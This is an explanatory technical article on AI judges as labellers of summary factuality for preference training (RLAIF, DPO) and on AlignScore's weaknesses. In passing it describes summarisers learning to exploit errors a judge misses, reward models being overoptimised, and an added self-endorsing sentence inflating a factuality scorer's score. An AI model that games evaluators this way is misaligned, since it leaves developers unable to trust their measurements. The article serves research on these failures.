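# AI judges as labellers of summary factuality: reliability, cost and the effect of their errors on training

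## How an AI judge's verdict trains a summariser

A common way to train a language model to summarise uses comparisons. A person reads an article and two candidate summaries and picks the better one, and training on thousands of these choices steers the model (the summariser) towards the kind of summary that wins. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because people are slow and cost money, developers also use another model, a judge, to make the choices, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge can be a general-purpose language model prompted to pick the better summary, or a dedicated scorer such as AlignScore, a smaller model trained to rate a text against its source. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, which go into the training data along with the correct verdicts.

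Here is an invented news item, complete in three sentences. Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library for repairs. The work will cost £340,000 and take six months. Readers can use the Mill Road branch in the meantime. And here are two summaries of it:

- Summary A: Harwick's Elm Street library will close for six months for repairs costing £340,000.
- Summary B: Harwick's Elm Street library will close for six months for repairs costing £430,000, and readers can use the Mill Road branch until it reopens.

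B covers more of the article than A and reads as smoothly, but it gets the cost wrong. This is an ordinary mistake. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) includes quantities, entities, relations and times among the unsupported details that fluent summarisers introduce.

### Factual, true and good

Here, a summary is factual if the source article supports every statement in it. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) defines factual consistency in much the same way, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that researchers have used several names for the same phenomenon. One of those names is faithfulness. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness to the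 input document, which is the property defined here, from factuality in the wider sense of being true.

A summary's factuality doesn't always match its truth. Suppose the reporter misheard the treasurer and the repairs will cost £430,000. Then A is factual but false, while B has the right figure but is unfactual because nothing in the article supports it. A summary would also be unfactual if it correctly added that the library opened in 1908 when the article didn't mention this. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that about 30% of the entities that a leading summariser of the time generated were hallucinated, and that more than half of those were correct.

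Whether human or model summaries score higher for factuality can depend on what their claims are checked against. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checked claims against outside knowledge and found human-written summaries ahead of model-written ones by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. Earlier work had favoured the models, but typically checked claims against the source alone. The source-only check is practical for labelling training data because the judge needs only the article.

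Overall quality is different from factuality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that established this way of training summarisers, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people rate summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Accuracy was the degree to which the original post contains the summary's statements, so it is close to factuality. If summary B has better coverage than summary A but is less accurate, a person could reasonably prefer B overall. That label would be right as a record of overall preference but wrong as a record of which summary is more factual.

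### From a verdict to a reward

The summariser usually starts as a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written summaries. For each article, the developer samples two summaries, from this model or from several, and submits the pair for a verdict. Stiennon and colleagues used paid labellers to judge summaries of Reddit posts. RLAIF replaces the human labeller with an AI and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this statistically as replacing the probability that a human prefers one text to the other with the probability that an AI does.

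Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google's test of AI labels on Reddit summaries, turned a judge's preference into a probability. Their prompt contained instructions, the text, the two summaries and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=", after which the judge's next token should be "1" or "2". They took the log-probabilities of both tokens and used the softmax to rescale them into two probabilities that sum to one. They did this twice for each pair, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the results. If a judge gives summary A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second, the average is 0.6, and the stored preference label is [0.6, 0.4]. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label keeps only the winner, [1, 0]. With a scorer that rates summaries one at a time, the summary with the higher score is labelled as preferred.

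The stored labels now train a reward model, which takes an article and one summary and returns a single number. For a hard label the loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the article, $y_w$ the summary that won, $y_l$ the summary that lost, and $r(x, y)$ the reward model's score for summary $y$ of article $x$. The logarithm is the natural one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, $\sigma$ of the gap in scores is the probability that $y_w$ wins. Training changes the reward model's parameters so as to make the average loss over all the pairs small.

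Say the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, and the label names A the winner. The gap is 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, and the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. Now let the judge have been fooled, so that the label names B. The gap becomes −0.8, $\sigma(-0.8)$ is about 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The slope of the loss, which is what actually moves the scores, has size 0.31 under the correct label and 0.69 under the wrong one. So on a pair that the reward model already orders correctly, one wrong label pulls more than twice as hard as one right label. (Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.)

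The version for soft labels weighs both outcomes:

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here $p$ is the judge's probability for A, and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. With the label [0.6, 0.4] and the same gap of 0.8, the loss is 0.69. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, at a gap of about 0.41, so training on this label would narrow the gap. With a hard label, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. Soft labels therefore limit the harm from verdicts given with low confidence, but not from wrong verdicts given with high confidence.

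### From a reward to a summariser

In the reinforcement learning step, the summariser writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, and gave it this reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The summariser in training gives summary $y$ the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward penalises drift from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a summary that has become ten times as probable has its reward reduced by 0.23. The average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the summariser's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability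 distribution is from another.

The penalty keeps the summariser from collapsing into a single style of answer, and it keeps the output close to the kind of summary the reward model could score accurately. Stiennon and colleagues showed that the second purpose matters by training summarisers against an early reward model with penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better, but with heavier optimisation labellers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with their preferences. People supplied all the labels in that experiment, so this failure can happen without an AI judge.

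Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, does without the separate reward model. The argument is short. For any reward $r$, the summariser that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form: its probability for $y$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

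$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible summary. But it depends only on the article, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two summaries of the same article. Putting that difference into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

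Here $\rho(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed the probability of summary $y$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the summariser's parameters, which are now the only ones being trained. The limit on drift is still there, implicit in the use of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. At the start, $\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ both equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63.

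### Where an error gets in

Developers can also skip the labels and use the judge's score as the reward. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate each new summary from 1 to 10 during training and took the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each. If the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to an 8, 0.3 to a 7 and 0.2 to a 6, the score is 7.3, which becomes 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The judge's errors reach the summariser differently in each of these three uses.

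When the judge labels data for a reward model, its errors become part of a fixed dataset. The reward model fits many labels at once, so correct labels on similar pairs can offset a wrong one. The reward model also adds errors of its own, and reinforcement learning then pushes the summariser towards summaries that the reward model overrates.

DPO trains the summariser directly on the labels, with no reward model in between where correct labels could outvote a wrong one. If the judge labels B the winner, the update raises the probability of B, which has the wrong cost, and lowers that of the correct summary. The update's weight grows with how strongly the summariser's probabilities, relative to those it started with, disagree with the label. As in the calculation above, a wrong label therefore has the largest effect on a summariser that had ranked the pair correctly. *Reinforcement Learning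 for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant for noisy labels that replaces the weights of 1 and 0 with $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed chance that a label is wrong. This variant has the same form as the soft-label loss.

If the judge's score is itself the reward, the judge can introduce new errors at every training step, on whatever the summariser is writing at that point. One advantage, which Lee and colleagues give as a reason for the design, is that the judge scores the summariser's current output. A reward model learns from an early summariser's output, so it becomes less reliable as the summariser changes. The drawback of using the judge's score directly is that the summariser can learn to make the errors the judge misses. If the judge never checks figures, for example, the summariser is not penalised for getting a cost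 wrong.

The damage an error does also depends on whether it follows a pattern. A label error is random if its occurrence is unrelated to the features of the summaries. For example, a judge might return the wrong verdict on one pair in ten, whatever the pair, and would probably get that pair right on a second try. *Rating Roulette* (2025) studies language-model judges that are inconsistent with themselves. A judge that favours whichever summary comes first also makes random errors if the order is shuffled, because position in the prompt is not a feature of a summary.

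Systematic label errors recur with some feature of the summaries, so they add up over many pairs, whereas random errors partly cancel. If a judge repeatedly picks the longer summary despite a wrong figure in it, its labels will train the reward model to favour length over accuracy. Reward models can also learn to favour length from human labels. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. Their larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, but only 62.6% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators in those cases. Researchers have also trained reward models on deliberately wrong labels to measure the effect on the learned reward.

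### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Judge agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same summary as people did, measured on the labels before any training. Soft labels are rounded first, so [0.6, 0.4] and [0.99, 0.01] count as the same verdict. A target of 100% is not sensible because people disagree with one another. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed among themselves on 73%. If people chose on overall quality, high agreement with them is weak evidence that the judge detects wrong numbers.

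Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs, labelled by people, on which the reward model gives the preferred summary a higher score. It can exceed the judge's own agreement with people if training has averaged out some of the judge's random errors. Neither DPO nor training on the judge's scores uses a separate reward model, so this measure doesn't apply to them.

The developer's final goal is a good summariser, and measuring its quality requires new summaries. People usually compare these with another summariser's, which gives a win rate, the share of comparisons that each summariser wins. A study of factuality needs a narrower measure, such as the share of summaries with no unsupported statement. An accurate reward model does not guarantee a good summariser. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation moves the summariser towards texts that were rare or absent in the preference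 data, and accuracy on the pairs in that data is weak evidence of accuracy on those texts. Google tested two sets of AI labels, and the set with higher judge agreement produced a less accurate reward model but a summariser that people preferred.

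## How AlignScore rates a summary against its article

AlignScore rates how well an article supports its summary on a scale from 0 to 1. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes the procedure and proposes a way to improve it.

AlignScore splits the article into chunks of about 350 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the summary into sentences. A classifier then reads every pairing of a chunk with a sentence and estimates the probability that the chunk supports the sentence. The classifier is a retrained copy of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that reads text but doesn't write it. For each sentence AlignScore keeps only the highest probability, since one supporting passage is enough, and it averages these maxima over the summary:

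$$f(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\, a(c_i, s_j)$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the sentences of summary $y$, the $c_i$ are the chunks of the article, and $a(c_i, s_j)$ is the classifier's probability that chunk $c_i$ supports sentence $s_j$. The classifier scores each chunk against each sentence, so three chunks and four sentences require twelve scores.

The classifier's training data came from more than 30 existing datasets for seven tasks: natural language inference, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic textual similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. AlignScore's developers rewrote every example as a context, a claim and a label. For example, natural language inference means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither, so the premise became the context and the hypothesis became the claim. This gave 4.7 million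 examples, and training took five days on eight V100 GPUs.

### One wrong sentence among several right ones

The earlier Harwick library article, in which the repairs cost £340,000, is short enough to fit in one chunk. Here are two new summaries of it, with a score for each sentence. The summaries and scores are invented.

| Two-sentence summary | Score | Four-sentence summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
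| The Elm Street library will close for six months. | 0.97 | Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library. | 0.95 |
| The repairs will cost £430,000. | 0.35 | The repairs will take six months. | 0.96 |
| | | Readers can use the Mill Road branch in the meantime. | 0.94 |
| | | The repairs will cost £430,000. | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.66 | Average | 0.80 |

If two summaries contain the same unsupported sentence and their other sentences score equally well, the longer summary gets the higher average. When the other sentences score 0.95, an unsupported sentence that scores 0.35 lowers the average of an $n$-sentence summary by $0.6/n$, which is 0.30 for two sentences, 0.15 for four and 0.06 for ten. Neither summary is factual, and scoring each by its worst sentence would give both 0.35.

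Because AlignScore averages its sentence scores, adding well-supported sentences can raise a summary's score without fixing its error. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* tests this by having GPT-4o insert an unrelated sentence from the source into human-written summaries of legal judgments, science-fiction stories and computer science papers. On the legal summaries, which averaged about four sentences, the mean AlignScore rose from 0.52 to 0.58. Averaging would predict about 0.61 if the inserted sentence scored a perfect 1. On the story summaries, which were longer, the mean rose from 0.18 to 0.22, where the same assumption predicts 0.24. On the paper summaries, it rose from 0.21 to 0.26, which is more than averaging can explain, since the predicted score is 0.23.

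An added sentence can raise a summary's AlignScore rating without containing any facts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) took a one-sentence summary about the release of the PlayStation 4 and added a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document, which raised the score from 0.33 to 0.76. The added sentence scores 0.93 by itself, so averaging the two sentences' scores would give only 0.63, and something else must explain the rest of the rise. They picked that example by hand, but across their test data such additions raised the scores of AlignScore and three other automatic scorers by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the actual errors in a summary did.

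### Evidence in two places, and sentences out of context

The classifier checks a summary sentence against one chunk of the article at a time. A long article might report near the top that repairs will cost £340,000 and, many paragraphs later in a different chunk, that the council has set aside £200,000. The sentence "The council has set aside less than the repairs will cost" is then factual, but neither chunk supports it alone, so its maximum score across the chunks is low. A summary that combines information from different parts of the article can therefore score lower than one that repeats a single passage.

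*Stress Testing* gives some evidence for this. For long documents, it replaced the 350-token chunks with shorter extracts containing the source sentences most similar to the summary sentence and a fixed number of neighbours on each side. The same legal summaries averaged 0.36 with no neighbours, 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. The average for the story summaries rose from 0.10 to 0.18 to 0.24. AlignScore also gave sharply lower scores to claims about legal documents and fiction when their meaning overlapped with many parts of the source. These claims are the most likely to need scattered evidence.

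These numbers probably overstate the problem for ordinary AlignScore. Sentences in the legal judgments average 28 tokens, so even the widest extract was about 140 tokens, much shorter than a normal chunk. Nobody rated the summaries for factuality, and some of the rise could come from the classifier wrongly finding support in the extra text.

AlignScore also scores each summary sentence without the sentences around it. Suppose a summary reads "Treasurer Ann Cole presented the plan. She voted against it." In the article, it was the mayor, also a woman, who voted against it. Read alone, the summary's second sentence matches the passage about the mayor and could score well. A correct sentence can also score poorly if the classifier cannot identify whom its pronoun refers to.

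Neither Ramprasad and Wallace nor *Stress Testing* isolates this weakness. The closest test is in *Stress Testing*, which rewrites summaries into simpler sentences. Splitting a long sentence tends to make its parts more dependent on one another. After the rewrite, AlignScore's average rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on the legal summaries and fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on the stories. These changes show no sign of a large penalty for correct summaries, but testing how AlignScore handles wrong referents would require summaries that contain them.

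### Gaps that mean nothing

A difference between two scores is only useful if it's larger than the differences that harmless changes produce, and often it isn't. When GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries, their average AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38. An automatic check flagged only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences as contradicting the originals, so new errors are unlikely to explain the drop. The drop is as large as the gap between the two library summaries. The effect depends heavily on the kind of text, since paraphrasing lowered the average by only 0.02 for stories and 0.01 for scientific papers.

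The score for a single sentence can change much more. Wang and colleagues report that AlignScore gave 0.98 to a claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains are typically "2,000 ft" high, but 0.02 to the same claim with the height written as "2000 ft". Changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a claim about Napoleon's wife lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97.

They also measured this on larger sets of altered names and numbers, using the AUC, the percentage chance that a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one. Random scoring would get 50. AlignScore got 86.4 on numbers and 64.3 on names. The name test is hard because most of its errors change one or two letters, such as "Smith" to "Smyth".

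### Retraining on a tenth of the data

Wang and colleagues traced some of AlignScore's mistakes to its training data. Many question-answering datasets contain only right answers, so AlignScore's developers had a language model generate wrong ones. Some of these were the same as the right answer or nearly so, which meant the classifier was trained on supported claims labelled as unsupported. Wang and colleagues removed these examples with a similarity filter. Another model had rewritten questions and answers as statements, often badly, so they joined each question to its answer instead. They also dropped four datasets that didn't help and every example with a context of 512 tokens or more, where truncation might cut off the evidence. Taking 20,000 examples from each remaining dataset left 452,000, about a tenth of the original total.

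RoBERTa trained on this smaller set reached an average AUC of 84.1 over three collections of factuality tests, against 83.2 for AlignScore. The larger gain came with a change of model. DeBERTa, a newer model that already had training in natural language inference, reached 86.0 on the same cleaned data. Adding about 40,000 synthetic examples of altered names and numbers brought it to 86.4, and Wang and colleagues named the result LIM-RA. (They ran AlignScore without its rules for tidying text before scoring, and it did worse than its developers had reported, so the true gain may be smaller.)

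Cleaning the data did not improve the score on names. Adding synthetic examples raised DeBERTa's score on them from 64.0 to 84.8, though the test items came from the same process as those examples. The score on numbers rose from 88.0 to 91.8. LIM-RA still splits the article into chunks and averages over the summary's sentences, so a wrong sentence in a long summary lowers its score as little as it lowers AlignScore's.

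### From two scores to a label

Simply naming the higher-scoring summary as the winner throws away the size of the gap: 0.80 against 0.66 produces the same label, [1, 0], as 0.98 against 0.02. A minimum-gap rule keeps a pair only if

$$|f(y_A) - f(y_B)| \ge \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The two library summaries differ by 0.14. With $\tau = 0.1$ the longer one still wins, and with $\tau = 0.2$ the pair drops out of the training data. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset that covers more than summaries, follows a rule of this kind. Eight language models scored the answers, and its developers kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 2 points, which still left about a million pairs.

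The rule removes close calls, which should include many of the random errors, but like soft labels it doesn't help with confident mistakes such as the one over "2000 ft". It is also stricter on long summaries. If two summaries of $n$ sentences are identical except for one sentence, which scores 0.95 in one and 0.35 in the other, their overall scores differ by $0.6/n$. A threshold of 0.2 therefore keeps the pair if the summaries have up to three sentences and drops it if they have more. The dropped pairs would have been good training data, because the two summaries differ only in the error.

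Counting errors avoids this, because a count doesn't shrink as the summary grows. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) uses a similar approach for patient summaries. The rejected summary must contain at least one claim that a verifier flags, and the number of flagged claims in the preferred summary must stay below a cap.

A gap rule also ignores how high the scores are. A pair at 0.35 and 0.15 passes just as a pair at 0.95 and 0.75 does, though it trains the summariser to prefer a text that is probably unsupported. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference data for general assistants, tested the effect of score level while controlling the gaps. Models did 9.35 points better across its benchmarks when the better answer in each training pair scored at least 8 than when it scored 6 or less.

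Another option is to keep every pair and include the score gap in the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) modifies DPO so that the preferred summary must lead by a margin that grows with the score gap. On Reddit summaries scored by people, this method won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons with ordinary DPO at five sampling temperatures, a small advantage at best. If the scores came from AlignScore, the pairs it ranked wrongly by the widest gaps would get the largest margins in favour of the worse summary.

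### A check against people

In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) tested whether people agreed with some of AlignScore's verdicts. They had trained two summarisers of Reddit posts with DPO. One learned from human preference labels. The other learned from pairs of its own outputs, with no judge involved, and a summary from beam search (a search for the most probable text) always counted as better than a randomly sampled one. They measured the results with AlignScore, as *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) also does.

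The comparison used 100 posts for which AlignScore scored one summary above 0.5 and the other below. Each summariser had the higher score on 50 posts. People preferred the higher-scoring summary in 35 of the 50 cases where it came from the summariser trained without human labels, and in 34 of the 50 where it came from the other. That is 69% overall, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 77%, above the 50% expected by chance.

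It is less clear whether it did so by detecting errors. The 69% comes from a question about which summary better conveyed the post's most important points, and a summary can do that by covering more. A separate question asked which summary had consistency problems with the post. Raters named the one from the summariser trained on human labels in 36 cases, the other in 29, both in 25 and neither in 10. Choi and colleagues don't break these answers down by which summary AlignScore preferred, so the rate of agreement on factuality is unknown, but AlignScore can have matched the rater in at most 65 of the 100 cases. In the other 35, the rater faulted both summaries or neither, while AlignScore had scored one above 0.5 and the other below.

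Ten students each judged ten posts. Only one student saw each post, so it is unknown how often two would have agreed. The rate at which people agreed in Stiennon and colleagues' project suggests that 69% may not be far below human performance, though that project used different pairs.

The sample is also a poor guide to ordinary training data, because it leaves out every pair with both scores on the same side of 0.5. Choi and colleagues excluded these pairs because the summaries differed too little for people to judge. With beam search, the two summarisers averaged 0.88 and 0.92, which is possible only if both summaries scored above 0.5 on at least 59% of posts. A developer who labels every pair also relies on AlignScore for the kind excluded here, where it probably agrees with people less often. Even the pairs in the sample could have close scores, since 0.51 against 0.49 would have qualified.

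## How often language-model judges miss factual errors

The most direct test of whether a judge notices unsupported statements is to give it texts that people have already checked against the source. Several benchmarks do this with single summaries or sentences.

Most of them use balanced accuracy, which *Verify with Caution* (2025) defines as the average of two rates. For summaries, these are the share of factual summaries that the judge passes and the share of unfactual ones that it flags. Suppose 85 out of 100 summaries are factual and a judge passes all 100. It is right 85% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%, which is what random guessing would score on average.

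### Scores on human-labelled summaries

Early results were poor. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) tested language models and specialised checkers on AggreFact, which pools human labels for news summaries from earlier datasets, and none reached 80%. On two parts of AggreFact, *FIZZ* (2024) measured 62.5% and 69.6% for AlignScore, and 56.3% and 62.7% for ChatGPT with a simple prompt.

The summaries in those parts came from models that predate ChatGPT. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, added three sets with summaries from newer models. Crowd workers had marked the errors in one of them, RAGTruth. TofuEval has human labels for summaries of meetings. For FaithBench, 11 annotators, mostly specialists in detecting unsupported text, checked ten models' summaries of each article. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in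 per cent:

| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| AlignScore, one claim at a time | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter checker | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

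AlignScore does little better than chance on the three newer sets when it scores whole summaries. It improves on average when a language model first splits each summary into separate claims, as one would expect if averaging hides errors.

The FaithBench scores are low because *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses articles on which popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries. The scores therefore describe hard cases rather than typical training data. They also depend on how borderline cases are treated. Bao and colleagues counted questionable statements as errors and got 56.3% for GPT-4o. Tamber and colleagues used nearly the same prompt but left out the borderline summaries, among other changes, and got 62.5%.

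Judges are much more accurate when they see human-annotated examples. Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge method shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with annotators' marks. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0%, whereas no judge had exceeded 68.8% without examples. But people must first annotate several summaries of every article, which makes sense only for a developer who wants many labels per article.

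*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a wider benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets of claims that people had labelled against documents. Besides summaries, it includes answers from search engines and sentences from Wikipedia. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a later version with 11 datasets, and on a twelfth dataset, HoVer, whose claims need several steps of reasoning. It used a cleaned copy because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

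Their metric is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsupported and supported claims. For unsupported claims, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged claims that are really unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags). The scores below therefore aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies above. The last column averages the scores on the four datasets that consist of summaries.

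| Judge | All 12 datasets | 4 summary datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 71 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | 74 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 81 |
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 | 84 |

FaithLens is Si and colleagues' own checker, trained on explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2. The cleaning may also have raised the language models' scores, since the search for bad labels focused on cases where several language-model judges disagreed with the human annotators. AlignScore reads each sentence alone, but its average barely changed, from 75.6 to 75.4, when GPT-4.1 rewrote the claims to make sense without their context.

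VeriGray, a benchmark from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), has the most detailed labels. Two graduate students in language processing labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, searching the web when the article alone was not enough to label a sentence. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and MiniCheck 60.8%. GPT-5's score may be inflated, because it was one of five models whose disagreement prompted the annotators to recheck a label.

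A judge's score can change greatly from one benchmark to the next. Llama-3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 92.0% in an earlier sentence-level test, but 77.3% on labels pooled from four other sources in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024). On the same pooled labels, GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 64.0%. Recent models also differ widely. On one English test set in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which covers more than summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 71.3%.

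### Missed errors and disputed ones

Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. On VeriGray, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, but it flagged 71.0% of the unsupported sentences and missed the other 29%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged only 6% of the supported sentences.

DeepSeek-V3 was far more lenient, flagging 21.3% of the unsupported sentences and passing 99.5% of the supported ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons before it answers, flagged 64.7% and passed 94%. It caught about three times as many errors as V3 but also raised more false alarms.

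How lenient a judge is depends on the task as well as the model. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark answers to trivia questions against reference answers. They report that the judges tended to be lenient, but the ones that agreed best with people rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones.

Judges have particular trouble with statements that are true but not in the article, which FaithBench calls benign. Even with annotated examples, o3-mini passed 60% of the summaries in which these were the worst fault (50 of 84), compared with 19% of those with clear errors (74 of 396). In VeriGray, 9% of sentences need outside knowledge to verify, and the judges mostly labelled them as supported. In one example, the article reports how often the golfer Jack Nicklaus received a green jacket, and the summary says how often he won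 the Masters. To verify the summary, a reader has to know that the winner gets the jacket. Training on such verdicts won't teach a summariser to stop adding background from memory, and some of what it adds will be wrong.

There is less evidence about ordinary types of error. Oh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name the type of each error. It correctly classified 52.5% of wrong entities, such as names, 40.5% of wrong predicates, 20.0% of wrong links between statements and none of the wrong pronoun references, which were rare in its training data. But a judge can detect an error without classifying it correctly, so these figures don't show how often it misses each type.

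People disagree about many of the same cases. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. After the annotators had discussed their differences, alpha was 0.748 on summaries that were either clean or clearly wrong, but 0.58 when questionable statements formed a separate category. Before the discussion, it was sometimes as low as 0.

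When a judge disagrees with a benchmark's label, the label may be wrong. According to one FaithBench summary, the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. In the article, the record was the total of five that all the players scored that day. Of four annotators, two called the sentence questionable and one called it benign, while Ding and colleagues labelled it fabricated. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* examined cases where GPT-4 disagreed with AggreFact and concluded that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels were wrong.

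### Length and self-preference

Judges may also favour a summary for reasons unrelated to its facts. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured long sentences, but gives no measurement for summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* offers some indirect evidence against a strong preference for length. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared human-written summaries with summaries by the other models. They preferred the human summary in 70% to 95% of comparisons, and crowd workers did so in 66% to 90%, although the human summaries were shorter on average. A weaker preference for length could still decide between two otherwise similar summaries, and summaries will often be similar if one summariser wrote both.

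A judge that checks sentences one by one can have the opposite bias. Suppose it rejects a summary if it flags any sentence, and it wrongly flags 6% of factual sentences, as GPT-5 did. If these errors are independent, a factual four-sentence summary passes with probability $0.94^4$, or 78%, and a factual eight-sentence summary passes with probability 61%. The summariser would then learn to write shorter summaries even though its longer ones were accurate.

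Self-preference is harder to measure because a judge may rank its own text first when that text really is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) handles this by subtracting a reference score for quality from the score a judge gives its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with other judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to favour something in the text itself.

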